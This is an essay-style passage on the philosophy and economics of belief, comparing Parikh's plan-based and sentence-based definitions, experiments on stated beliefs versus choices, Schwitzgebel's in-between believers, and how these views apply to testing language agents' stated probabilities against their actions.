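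Parikh treats speech as a kind of choice. When someone asks the agent "Do you think it is raining?", she can answer "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". She *endorses* the sentence by answering "Yes" and *denies* it by answering "No". Her belief state is *incomplete* if she endorses some sentences but fails to endorse one that follows from them, and logically *incoherent* if she denies one that follows. Parikh counts the slave boy's initial belief state as both incomplete and incoherent, since he thought that a square of side 4 had an area of 8 but knew enough arithmetic to see otherwise.

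An agent who wants to stay dry will usually take her umbrella when she would also answer "Yes". For Parikh this is only a practical matter, since no rule of logic connects the two choices. He had tied them more closely in *Propositions, propositional attitudes and belief revision* (1999), where each person has a "theory" consisting of the sentences she accepts, and she both acts and speaks from it. If it contains the sentence that there is cold water in the fridge, she goes to the fridge when she is thirsty and tells a thirsty friend to look there. It is hard to see how her actions could fail to match her sincere words if both come from the same sentences. The later account allows for such a mismatch by defining two kinds of belief.

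### E-belief and the dog's plan

An observer watching a dog dig for a bone can tell roughly what the dog's plan is, even if the dog has no language and no notion of truth. The observer has in mind a *context*, K, containing the situations worth considering. K leaves out possible but strange situations, such as those in which the laws of physics fail, because a plan only needs to work in normal circumstances.

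Let W(P) be the set of situations in K where plan P works, and let T(A) be the set of situations where sentence A is true. Parikh's definition is then:

An agent with plan P e-believes A if every situation in W(P) is also in T(A).

So the agent e-believes whatever has to be true, in the context, for its plan to work. "Work" can mean that the agent can carry out the plan, or that the agent gets what it wants from it. The dog's case shows how these two meanings differ.

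| Situation | Can the dog dig? | Does the dog get a bone? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft ground, bone below | Yes | Yes |
| Soft ground, no bone | Yes | No |
| Hard ground, bone below | No | No |
| Hard ground, no bone | No | No |

If the plan works whenever the dog can dig, the dog e-believes that the ground is soft, because the ground is soft in both situations where digging is possible. It does not e-believe that there is a bone, because one of those situations has none. If the plan works only when the dog gets a bone, it works in just one situation, and the dog e-believes both that the ground is soft and that there is a bone.

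Donald Davidson argued that a dog cannot believe there is a bone where it is digging, because it lacks the concept of a bone. In *Belief, Behavior and Bisimulation* (2009), a set of lecture slides, Parikh answers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, yet nobody denies that he had beliefs about trees. The comparison is imperfect, because Putnam at least knew that both were trees, and a dog may not know anything comparable about bones. But the definition of e-belief does not depend on it, since only the observer has to understand the sentence "There is a bone below".

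The slides also mention people who worked in the Sundarbans, where tigers attack from behind. They wore masks on the backs of their heads so that a tiger would think they were facing it. In 1987 tigers killed 29 people without masks and nobody wearing one, but without knowing how many people wore masks, we can't tell how much protection the masks gave. Eventually the masks stopped fooling the tigers and the attacks resumed, which fits Parikh's view that the masks had given the tigers a false belief.

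### One plan and several

E-belief obeys logic within a single plan. Suppose an agent e-believes A and e-believes "if A then B":

1. Both sentences are true in every situation where the plan works.
2. So B is true in all of those situations too, and the agent e-believes B.

Parikh finds it odd that creatures without language turn out to be logically omniscient. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it is true in every situation, so the dog e-believes it when it digs. Seel (1991), in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems*, found something similar in artificial agents that respond through fast mechanisms instead of manipulating formulas. A theorist can still describe what such an agent knows, but under that description the agent is again logically omniscient, in a new form.

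This seems harmless for the dog. Its e-belief in Goldbach's conjecture means only that there is no situation in which the dog gets its bone and the conjecture is false, which would be true whatever the dog was doing. The result is more awkward for plans that cannot succeed. Parikh gives an example of an incoherent plan, in which someone plans to make money by buying high and selling low. This plan works in no situation, so W(P) is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so by the definition the trader e-believes every sentence, including that pigs fly. Parikh wanted a theory in which people with muddled beliefs don't believe everything, so he needs another way to describe this trader. An observer could say that the trader plans to buy now and sell later, and only hopes for a profit.

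Different plans can lead to conflicting e-beliefs. One of Parikh's examples is a girl who came home from kindergarten every day and played in the street with her older sister. One day her sister was ill, and the girl visited her in her bedroom, then went out into the street to play with her. The visit required her sister to be in bed, while the game required her to be outside. An adult might similarly drive a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday and then arrange a meeting three days later that the colleague has to attend.

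*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a related idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argued that people miss what follows from their beliefs partly because those beliefs are divided among separate states. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed this idea by saying that a person has access to different information under different conditions. The driver can use the fact about the holiday when on the way to the airport, but not when looking at a calendar.

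Parikh treats conflicts between plans as possible but unwise. Suppose Tom advises Sue to take her umbrella and leaves his own at home. If it rains, he will get wet, and if it stays dry, Sue will be annoyed that she carried an umbrella for nothing. Parikh says that someone who chooses like this is making a Dutch book against himself. He thinks people gradually learn some logic because such choices leave them worse off.

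The comparison with a Dutch book is too strong. A Dutch book leaves its victim worse off than if she had not bet. Tom is only worse off than if he had known the weather, which can happen to anyone who has to choose without knowing. Suppose that, of the umbrellas in the earlier example, Sue has the one that costs 1 to carry and Tom has the one that costs 2. Then she should take hers if the chance of rain is above 0.2, and he should take his only if it is above 0.4. If Tom thinks the chance is 0.3, he is right to advise Sue to take her umbrella and to leave his own at home. By the definition of e-belief, he believes in one plan that it will rain and in the other that it won't, though one degree of belief would explain both.

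### I-belief and Lois Lane

E-belief also doesn't distinguish between sentences that are true in all the same situations. In the Superman comics, the reporter Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Suppose she goes onto her balcony to talk to Superman, a plan that works only if he is there. For an observer who knows his secret, Clark Kent is there in the same situations. Lois therefore e-believes that she will find Clark Kent on her balcony, but this e-belief is a poor guide to what she will do next.

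Parikh's other kind of belief is for agents with a language. Such an agent has a finite stock of sentences that she currently believes, and she adds and removes sentences over time. The stock need not be a literal list, and may just be the sentences she would assent to quickly. Her plans can include instructions such as "if this sentence is true, do one thing, otherwise do another" or "while this is true, keep doing that". To follow such an instruction, she looks for the sentence or its negation in her stock. If neither is there, she may try to derive one of them with the time and ability she has, or she may check by observation. For example, someone who is asked "Do you know the time?" usually checks a watch rather than saying no.

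The definition of i-belief comes from such a plan:

An agent i-believes A if she reaches a point where the appropriate action is "if A, do one thing, otherwise do another", and she does the first thing.

If A is also true, and in similar circumstances she would judge it true only when it was, Parikh says that she *i-knows* A.

Lois has invited Clark Kent to dinner and he hasn't given her a definite answer. She plans to ask him about it if she sees him. Then she sees Superman on the balcony. She adds "Superman is in front of me" to her stock, but not "I am seeing Clark Kent", so she says nothing about dinner. By this test she does not i-believe that she is seeing Clark Kent. If she had begun to suspect the truth, she might ask Superman whether he is Clark Kent and, if so, whether he is coming to dinner.

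The sentences in her stock don't have to match the exact wording she needs. If she plans to invite "Jack and Jill" and her stock contains "Jill and Jack are in front of me", she will easily derive the right sentence. In harder cases, how much she derives depends on her habits, mood and effort. In another of Parikh's examples, a woman phones her husband to say that she has a doctor's appointment at 2:30, then wonders whether he realized that she can't pick up their daughter at 3. He could infer this easily enough from what she said and what he already knows, but she can't be sure that he did.

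This limit on effort separates i-belief from an older view of machine knowledge. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, reported that researchers usually took a machine to know a fact if its state encoded a sentence expressing the fact, or if that sentence followed by logical rules from others it encoded. In Parikh's account, however, an agent i-believes a consequence only when her reasoning gets far enough for her to act on it.

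The definition of i-belief concerns which action the agent takes, and that action need not be speech. I-belief is therefore different from stated belief, though the two are easy to confuse. If Lois's plan is "if it is raining, close the window", she can show that she i-believes it is raining by closing the window in silence. Answering a question follows the same kind of plan. An honest agent who hears "Is A true?" tries to decide whether A is true, and then answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". A liar goes through the same steps but gives the opposite answer. As Parikh points out, an observer who knows that the agent is lying can take her statement that A is false as evidence that she believes A.

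People also have beliefs when none of their plans depend on them. Someone brushing her teeth still believes that the earth goes round the sun. Parikh explains this by continuity. The person says that the earth goes round the sun whenever she is asked, so it is reasonable to assume that she would also have said so between those times.

The definition of i-belief can give the wrong result when the agent is unsure. Parikh says that an agent who cannot settle a question may take whichever action she thinks is safest. Suppose her plan is "if the milk is off, throw it away, otherwise drink it". She sniffs it, can't decide, and throws it away to be safe. According to the definition, she i-believes that the milk is off, although she would say she didn't know if asked. The observer could rewrite her plan as "if the milk might be off, throw it away", and then the definition would give the right result.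 But the observer needs to know how unsure she was to see that the plan needs rewriting.

### When the words and the choice fail to match

Suppose an agent says that it is raining and wants to stay dry, but leaves her umbrella behind. Her statements may all be consistent with each other, but they don't fit her other choices, which Parikh calls an entirely different sort of incoherence. According to Parikh, an observer could conclude that she is irrational, that she is being deceptive, or that she does not know the language. The observer has to decide between these explanations by weighing the evidence, and for a language model, gathering that evidence requires separate experiments.

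His definitions help to show how the diagnoses differ. In all three cases she plans to go out without an umbrella and stay dry, which works only if it isn't raining, so she e-believes that it isn't. If she is deceiving someone, she follows the plan "if it isn't raining, say that it is" because she i-believes that it isn't raining. Her beliefs therefore agree, and only her statement conflicts with them. Similarly, if she doesn't know the language, she may think that "It is raining" means that the weather is fine. She then believes that it is dry and has tried to say so.

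Her beliefs conflict only if she is irrational. In that case, she i-believes that it is raining when she answers the question, but e-believes that it is not raining when she goes out. Parikh considers saying that she believes the sentence "It is raining" but disbelieves the proposition it states. He adds that people are uncomfortable with this description and prefer to say that she is lying or confused.

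### What the observer has to supply

To attribute an e-belief, an observer has to know the agent's plan. A dog that digs only because it enjoys digging has a plan that works wherever the ground is soft, so it doesn't e-believe that there is a bone. If the observer keeps watching and sees the dog stop at a bone and carry it off, the dog was probably looking for one. But it may have planned to try one spot after another until it found a bone. That plan needs only a bone somewhere in the garden, so the dog doesn't e-believe that there is one in this spot.

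An agent's e-beliefs depend just as much on which situations the observer includes in the context K. Parikh reports that chickens prefer mercury to water, presumably because it looks more like water to them than water does. If K contained only situations in which the bowl held mercury, the chicken's plan to quench its thirst could work only where mercury was good to drink, so the chicken would e-believe that mercury was good to drink. Parikh does not want to attribute this belief to chickens. He says only that they go for a shiny liquid when thirsty, which works in the normal circumstances that K is meant to contain. Similarly, suppose a dog would be just as happy with a rubber bone as with a real one. If K contains no rubber bones, the dog e-believes that there is a bone below. Once the observer adds some, the dog e-believes only that there is something to chew.

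The definition of e-belief also has a problem with agents that take chances. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket in order to win. If her plan works only when she wins, she e-believes that she will win, however well she understands the odds. Parikh takes the idea of relating beliefs to plans from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and in discussing Hayek he says that a planner believes his plans will work out "or have a good chance of doing so". The formal definition leaves out this qualification, which wouldn't cover the lottery case anyway because a ticket doesn't have a good chance of winning.

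Similar questions come up for software. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, asked when an artificial agent knows something, and when the person or company it acts for can be said to know it too. In an example that is not Parikh's, a language model that books flights says it is unsure whether a traveller can make a short connection, but books it anyway.

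Suppose the agent's plan is to get the traveller to her destination on these flights. The plan works only in situations where she can make the connection, so the agent e-believes that she can. But if its plan is to complete the booking, the plan works as long as there are seats and the payment goes through. She misses her second flight in some of those situations, so the agent does not e-believe that she can make it, even though its words and its choice are the same in both cases.

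An observer could try to find out which plan the agent has by offering it another booking with the same price and arrival time but more time to change planes. An agent whose plan is to get the traveller to the destination has a reason to switch, while one whose plan is only to complete a booking does not. A developer might also have explicitly told the agent "if the connection can be made, book it, otherwise find a later flight". When it books the connection, it i-believes that the connection can be made, although it said it was unsure when asked directly. The conflict would then be between what it i-believes in its booking plan and what it says in its answering plan.

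The booking may still have been sensible. Suppose a later connection would certainly get the traveller there 2 hours later than the tight one, and missing the tight one would delay her by 5 hours. If the agent thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of making the tight connection, its expected delay is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 hours, which is less than the 2 hours for the later one. An agent that wants to minimise her expected delay should then book the tight connection and say that it is unsure she will make it. If it had put her chance at 50 per cent, the expected delay would have been 2.5 hours, and wanting to minimise that delay would no longer explain the booking.

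## When a person says one thing and does another, which is the belief?

An observer who knows how bad each delay would be for the traveller can see that the flight agent's doubt is consistent with its booking. Economists who run experiments on people set the prizes themselves, so they know the stakes and can count how often people act on the beliefs they state.

### How often choices fit stated beliefs

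In most of these experiments, two people play a game in which each player's prize depends on both players' choices. Each player also reports how likely she thinks each of the other's moves is, usually under a scoring rule that rewards honest reports. Her *best response* is the move with the highest expected prize if her stated belief is right. If she cares only about her expected prize but picks a different move, her choice doesn't match her stated belief.

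In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three possible moves per player. They saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from one game to the next. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would have failed in about two thirds.

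The pattern of failures suggests that the players thought harder about their opponents' prizes when they stated their beliefs than when they chose their moves. Suppose one of the opponent's moves pays him more than any other, whatever the first player does. She notices this and predicts that move when the experimenter asks what he will do, but when she picks her own move, she acts as if he might do anything.

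Other experiments have found a closer fit between stated beliefs and choices. Rey-Biel, in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, used ten games of the same size and found that 67.2 per cent of choices were best responses to the players' stated beliefs. Schotter and Trevino (2013), who review many such studies in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, regard Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's result as the strongest evidence that people don't act on their stated beliefs, but conclude from the rest that people generally do.

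Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, are less satisfied with how often choices match stated beliefs. In the seven earlier studies they list, 52 to 89 per cent of choices were best responses to those beliefs. The highest figure comes from games with only two moves, where a random choice would be right half the time. They think ordinary mistakes should affect only 5 to 10 per cent of choices.

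Some apparent mismatches between stated beliefs and choices may not be real. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment with repeated games in which some players kept choosing a move that was not the best response to their current beliefs, because they were trying to teach their partners to expect it. This cost them money at first but could earn them more later, so their choices fit their beliefs once the observer counts the later rounds.

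Wolff and Folli's own experiment leaves less room for such explanations. They showed 55 people 24 sets of four labelled boxes. For each set, the participant picked a box, and she could win €7 if it differed from the one a randomly chosen person had picked in an earlier experiment. If she thinks the chances that he picked each box are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, she should take the last box. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because there is only one prize, and she can't teach the other person anything, because he has already chosen. When participants' reported chances made a single box the best choice, they picked it 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random picking.

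Wolff and Folli's explanation is that people are often unsure what they believe. They imagine someone who bets a colleague a bottle of wine that her football team will win. During the conversation she puts the chance at 60 per cent. On the way home she remembers that a top scorer is injured and puts it at 33 per cent. Over the next few days her estimate keeps changing, although she learns nothing new. In their model, a person has a range of possible degrees of belief and draws one from it each time she needs to speak or act, so the number she reports can differ from the number she acts on.

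The effect can be large. Suppose she faces a simpler choice between two boxes, and one draw in five points to the wrong box, meaning the one she would avoid if she went by her average belief. Her report and her choice agree when both draws are right, which happens 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and when both are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). So they agree 68 per cent of the time, even though she faithfully reports one draw and acts on the other.

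Some direct evidence supports this. When Wolff and Folli asked people for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information, many gave different answers. Wolff and Folli had also shown participants up to 360 of the earlier choices before the participants picked a box. This did not make them more consistent on average, which surprised the researchers. Consistency rose with more information when the information agreed with the belief a participant reported, and fell when it didn't. The model can explain this, since evidence against what someone already thinks may leave them less sure. Wolff and Folli came up with the model after seeing this result, but they then tested it in two more experiments, and both supported it.

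Unsteady beliefs can't fully explain the mismatch, however. If people draw their reports and their choices from the same range of beliefs, the beliefs behind the two should be the same on average. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker estimated the average belief that would explain the players' choices in each game and the average that would explain their reports. In most games they rejected the hypothesis that the two were equal.

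One reason may be that asking people what they believe changes how they think. Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested this with a game in which one player chooses up or down and her partner chooses left or right. She wins $3.80 for up and left, and 20 cents for down and right. Otherwise, her partner wins 20 cents. In a single round, she should choose up if she thinks the chance of left is more than 5 per cent, because at 5 per cent both choices win her 19 cents on average (0.05 × $3.80 = 0.95 × $0.20).

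Each pair played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs, nobody had to state a belief. In 46 pairs, the players guessed their partner's next move before each round, with no reward for guessing right. In another 46 pairs, they stated a probability under the quadratic scoring rule. Asking for a probability changed how people played, but only in the early rounds and only among those who could win the $3.80. Asking for a simple guess had no such effect. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the big prize attracts players automatically, and that thinking about the partner's next move weakens the attraction. If they are right, an experimenter who asks for a belief before observing a choice has already influenced that choice.

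In an earlier version of the paper, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) also estimated each player's beliefs from what her partner had done in previous rounds. These estimates could predict her choices better than her stated beliefs did, though an earlier experiment by Nyarko and Schotter had found the opposite. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that a player may notice only that she feels inclined to choose up. To state a probability, she then has to work out what belief could explain the inclination, much as an observer would.

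People also depart from their stated beliefs when larger sums are involved. In *Are Stated Expectations Actual Beliefs?*, Liu and Palmer (2021) asked Americans how much they thought local house prices had risen over the past year and how much they expected them to rise over the next. Respondents then divided $1,000 between a savings account paying 2 per cent and a fund that followed local house prices, and had a chance of receiving the proceeds. In standard investment theory, past growth should affect this decision only through the investor's forecast, her uncertainty about it, or her attitude to risk.

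The 2,963 respondents put about 0.9 of a percentage point more into the housing fund for each extra percentage point of growth they forecast, after allowing for income, age and similar differences. But people with the same forecast also put in about 0.5 of a point more for each extra point of past growth they remembered. Further tests suggested that uncertainty and attitudes to risk did not explain this. In a later round of the survey, Liu and Palmer asked people what they had relied on, and 44 per cent said they relied more on past growth than on their own forecast. Several explained that the past had really happened, while the forecast was only a guess. Noise in the survey answers alone would not explain these replies.

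In Liu and Palmer's illustration, an investor forecasts growth of 11 per cent, remembers growth of 5 per cent, and invests as if she expected 7. The experiment can show that both 11 and 7 play a part in what she says and does, but deciding which of them she believes requires a view about what a belief is.

### Juliet, and the case for judging by deeds

Philosophers usually discuss a starker conflict. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She says so sincerely and can defend her view well. But she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does, and she expects less of black students' work. Unlike the football fan, she is sure of her view whenever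 she thinks about it, and her reactions have stayed the same for years.

Marcus holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires, needs and circumstances. Saying that it is so is one such action among many. Juliet speaks and argues as if the races were equal, but she doesn't act that way in most of her dealings with students. By Marcus's standard, she probably doesn't believe what she says, because her statements can't outweigh the rest of her behavior.

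Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues for a similar conclusion on practical grounds. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who passionately says that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. Daniel tips generously and tries to be nice, yet he talks down to the man who clears tables at a diner and listens more respectfully to people in good clothes. He can show class prejudice towards a housekeeper while lecturing them about its evils.

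According to Schwitzgebel, the facts don't settle whether Daniel believes in equal respect. We have to choose how to use the word "belief", as we do with "happiness" and "torture", and we should choose the use that draws attention to what matters most. If sincere agreement were enough for belief, Daniel could find out what he believes just by asking himself, and he would like the answer. If belief also depends on how he lives, he has to look at how he treats people.

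One might object that a definition can be good for us without being true. Schwitzgebel can reply that he relies on practical reasons only where more than one classification fits the facts. He would not, for example, accept them as grounds for calling a coffee mug a person. But this reply works only if more than one classification fits Juliet and Daniel, and people who think that sincere judgement determines what someone believes will deny that.

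Actions can also mislead us about what a person believes. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes Ben, who learns that roadworks have closed the bridge he takes to work. He tells people that he will have to go the long way round, but the next morning he sets off towards the bridge as usual. If we go by his driving, Ben believes that the bridge is open. But if he remembers the roadworks halfway there, he will turn round without learning anything new. A driver who really believed that the bridge was open would have to be told it was closed or see the barriers before turning round.

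Marcus could answer that turning round is an action too, and that we should consider what Ben would do in a wide range of circumstances. That seems right, but it means that some actions count for less than others, and the obvious reason to discount Ben's wrong turn is that he made it out of habit. People who favour words over deeds discount Juliet's surprise for the same reason.

### The case for sincere judgement

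*Intellectualism* is the view that a person believes what she sincerely judges to be true on reflection. It is close to the disquotational principle behind the puzzle about Pierre and London. An intellectualist says that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, and must therefore explain her contrary behaviour by something other than a belief.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word *alief* for an automatic reaction to how something seems, which brings certain thoughts, feelings and urges with it, whatever the person believes. Her best-known example is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. A visitor knows that the glass will hold her and says so sincerely, but she trembles, sweats and wants to get off. It would be odd to say that she believes she is about to fall, since she paid to walk out there. The drop still frightens her when she reminds herself that she is safe.

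Gendler argues for siding with the visitor's words because beliefs respond to evidence. The visitor would at once stop thinking she was safe if a guard shouted that the glass was cracking, but her trembling doesn't stop when the guard tells her that the glass is sound. Juliet likewise formed her judgement by reading studies and would revise it if she found them badly flawed, but reading them did not lessen her surprise at clever black students. On this argument, only her judgement behaves as a belief should.

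Marley-Payne denies that words and deeds differ in this way. A baseball fielder who sees the ball leave the bat can't say where it will land, but he runs to the right place. If someone told him where it would land, he could repeat that. His words respond to testimony, and his running responds to what he sees. Marley-Payne also imagines a man who keeps saying there is nothing wrong with eating meat, however many people describe the meat industry to him. He changes his mind when he goes to a slaughterhouse. His sincere judgement responds to one kind of evidence but not another, and the same may be true of the visitor's trembling.

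Reflection doesn't always help. Marley-Payne cites an experiment in which basketball experts predicted the result of a game. Those who first had to write out and analyse their reasons did worse than those who simply predicted. In another experiment, people who gave reasons were less accurate at guessing how long their own relationships would last.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players, by contrast, took better account of their opponents' prizes in what they said than in what they did, as an intellectualist would expect. So whether words or deeds follow the evidence more closely seems to depend on the task. Gendler may well be right about Juliet when it comes to race and intelligence, because people learn about research mostly through words. But that conclusion doesn't extend to the fielder, because it depends on the kind of evidence involved.

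### Two states, or an answer in between

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, proposed using two words. A *belief* guides what a creature does, so both dogs and people have beliefs. An *opinion* is a commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, so only language users have opinions. On this account, Juliet has the opinion that the races are equally intelligent, but her beliefs about her students are different. This explains why both her lectures and her reactions are predictable. It also explains how someone can change her opinion in an afternoon, by accepting an argument, while her behaviour takes years to change.

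The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from *acceptance*. He took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true when one thinks about it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Acceptance is a policy of using something as a premise in deciding what to do or say. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole trial on that basis, while feeling sure that he is guilty. She can hold both attitudes without being confused, and nobody needs to decide which is the real one.

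Cohen's distinction is less clearly helpful with Juliet. She feels that the races are equally intelligent, so she believes it in his sense. She also accepts it, because she uses it as a premise when she argues about university admissions. Her surprise at a black student's clever remark is neither a feeling about the general question nor a policy, so Cohen would need a third kind of state for it, perhaps an alief.

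Variation in a person's judgements and reactions is a problem for anyone who explains them with exactly two states, opinion and belief. Schwitzgebel calls it a cartoon to suppose that all of a person's explicit judgements are fair and all of her quick reactions biased. Daniel sometimes connects with a poor person and admires him, if he stops to listen and notices common ground. He also sees a labourer in a roomy aeroplane seat and an engineer squeezed into a small one nearby, and consciously thinks that something is wrong. A defender of two states could say that opinion and belief each come in degrees and change with the situation. But the more Daniel's reactions vary, the less we explain by attributing them to two states rather than five.

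Schwitzgebel thinks cases like Daniel's have no yes-or-no answer. Fully believing something means having a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it and feel confident of it. Juliet has some of these and lacks others, so she is somewhere between believing and not believing. He compares her with someone who is very brave in some ways and cowardly in others, such as a woman who will climb any mountain but can't bring herself to complain in a restaurant. Once we know how this woman behaves in each situation, we know everything there is to know about her courage, so it would be silly to keep asking whether she is *really* brave.

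People who have to deal with Juliet may find this unsatisfying. A black student deciding whether to take her course wants to know if she will mark his essays fairly, and he can't learn that from being told that she believes in equality, that she doesn't, or that she half believes in it. He needs to know how she marks essays, and the in-between view at least gives him a reason to ask. The view is weaker at explaining her actions. We usually explain what people do by what they believe, and Juliet's being in between can't explain why she argues for equality so confidently. To explain that, we have to mention the judgement she makes when she argues, and it is tempting to call that judgement a belief.

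### Making sense of words and deeds together

Donald Davidson and Dennett both defended *interpretationism*, the view that a person has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of everything she says and does. Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion fits within this view, since an interpreter may need both words. On this view, neither words nor actions take priority. Davidson held this because an interpreter can't understand someone's words without already assuming something about her beliefs. For example, the earlier speaker thinks that "It is raining" means that the weather is fine. An interpreter can discover her mistake only by assuming that she can see the weather, so he uses her beliefs to work out what she means as well as using her words to work out what she believes.

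The method works well for this speaker because one explanation fits much better than any other. Juliet's case is harder because two explanations fit. An interpreter could say that she believes in racial equality but habitually expects less from black students, or that she believes black students are less intelligent but has sincerely taught herself to reason and speak as if they weren't. Both descriptions predict that she will argue for equality in the seminar and look surprised ten minutes later, though they attribute different beliefs to her, just as Ann's bets on the weather could come from her own beliefs or from Beth's. If the evidence never favours one description, an interpretationist has to say that there is no further fact about which is right, and interpretationism is then hard to distinguish from Schwitzgebel's view.

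Someone who thinks beliefs are real states in the brain will want to look inside Juliet. In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) compare belief with gold. People once recognized gold by its colour and weight, but chemists found out what it is, and cognitive scientists may do the same for belief. They also describe research on a powerful painkiller called remifentanil, which worked twice as well when patients believed they were receiving it and had no effect when they believed they weren't, although it was still flowing into their veins. If a belief can cancel the effect of such a strong drug, it is hard to think of beliefs as only a handy way to summarize behaviour.

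The experiment is good evidence that beliefs have effects, but it doesn't help much in deciding what Juliet believes. Doctors had told the patients whether they were getting the drug, so the patients' beliefs were not in doubt. If scientists looked inside Juliet and found one state behind her arguments and another behind her surprise, they would still have to decide whether to call both states beliefs.

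Parikh's two definitions do not fit neatly under any single view. E-belief belongs with Marcus's view, since it depends only on what an agent does and what its plan requires. Like interpretationism, it also needs an observer to supply the plan. I-belief is closer to Cohen's acceptance than to intellectualism, because an agent shows it by acting on a sentence. Since Parikh keeps both, he is best grouped with those who think there are two states.

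Neither definition captures Juliet's bias very well. Suppose she always gives the hardest question to a white student because she wants a correct answer. Her plan works whenever that student knows the answer, even if every black student in the room knows it too. So she doesn't e-believe that the black students are less able. To reveal the bias, an observer would have to test whether she acts on it even when doing so leaves her worse off, for example whether she ignores a black student's raised hand and waits for a white student to come back into the room.

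### What carries over to an artificial agent

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply several of these views to *language agents*. These are language models with additional software that records, in ordinary sentences, what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One of its agents began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

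Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs on any view like Marcus's. The best candidate for a belief is a sentence stored in the agent's memory, because it affects both what the agent does and what it says. Interpretationists should agree, since the party is very hard to leave out of any explanation of why the agent had so many conversations. Schwitzgebel's view is more demanding, because his cluster of dispositions includes conscious feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on his view, a system with no conscious experience could still be a borderline believer. It would be borderline even if its words and actions agreed perfectly, whereas Juliet is borderline because her words and actions conflict.

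The party is an easy case because the agent's words and actions fit together. They can also conflict, because the software in Smallville gives the language model only the stored sentences that seem most important and relevant each time. Suppose an agent's memory contains the sentence "The café is closed on Tuesdays", but the software leaves it out when the agent plans Tuesday's party, and the agent invites everyone to the café. If a resident then asks about the café's opening hours, the software finds the sentence and the agent answers correctly.

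Marcus's test suggests that the agent didn't believe the café was closed, at least while it was planning. Anyone who identifies belief with the stored sentence will say that it believed this all along. The agent is rather like Ben driving towards the bridge, except that a researcher can read exactly which sentences the model had in its context window when it wrote the plan, while nobody can check what was on Ben's mind when he set off.

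Intellectualism is the hardest view to apply, because it depends on sincerity. We can tell that Juliet is sincere partly because we know what it is like to be sure of something, and partly because she has little reason to pretend in private. A language model can write that it has thought the matter over and is certain, but training may have made it likely to write this whether or not anything inside it corresponds to certainty. The problem is worse for Cohen's definition, because he defines belief in terms of feeling that something is true.

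Gendler doesn't mention feelings in her argument about evidence, so it applies more easily to models. A researcher can put a new fact into the prompt and see whether the model's answer, its choice, or both change. If only the answer changes, the choice resembles the trembling on the glass walkway. Marley-Payne's examples are a reason to try more than one kind of evidence. A model might change its choice when a tool returns a test result but not when a user mentions the same result.

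Schwitzgebel's practical argument also applies to models, though it does not always favour actions over statements. A hospital that lets a model order tests should care most about which tests it orders. If a doctor reads the model's probability and makes the decision herself, she has more reason to care about that probability.

A language model is much easier to test repeatedly than a person. Wolff and Folli could ask someone the same question twice within seconds, but she might remember her first answer. A researcher can put one question to a thousand separate instances of a model. If their stated probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.5, a single choice that fits 0.5 better than 0.2 is very little evidence of a gap between what the model says and what it does. If the answers are almost always close to 0.2 and the choices almost always require 0.5, variation between instances can't explain the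 gap.

Separate instances also avoid the problem that Rutström and Wilcox found, because the instance that makes the choice never sees the question about probability. But the researcher then has to assume that both instances have the same belief. Juliet's case doesn't require this assumption, because the same person argues for equality and is surprised by her students.

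## How can a language model's stated probabilities be tested against its choices?

It is easy to tell what Juliet says in a seminar from how she marks an essay. A language model's statements and choices are harder to tell apart because everything it produces is text. Researchers therefore have to decide which pieces of text count as choices before they can compare one instance's stated probability with another instance's choice.

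### When every output is text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would test a certain patient for kidney disease. She can ask it, but if the model writes "Yes", nothing happens to the patient. She can offer the model a bet that wins 20 points if the patient has the disease and loses 5 if not. Its choice then affects its score, though it can't use the points for anything. Or she can connect the model to a hospital's ordering system, where the right command sends a nurse to draw blood.

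Researchers often count answers about imaginary cases as choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compares the general principles models state with their responses to detailed scenarios, and calls the responses revealed preferences. Economists developed that term for what people choose in real settings, which often differs from what they say they prefer. By that standard, a model that says what it would do in an imaginary case has only made another statement. Andrew and Adams also used imaginary cases, but they could check their results against what the families later did.

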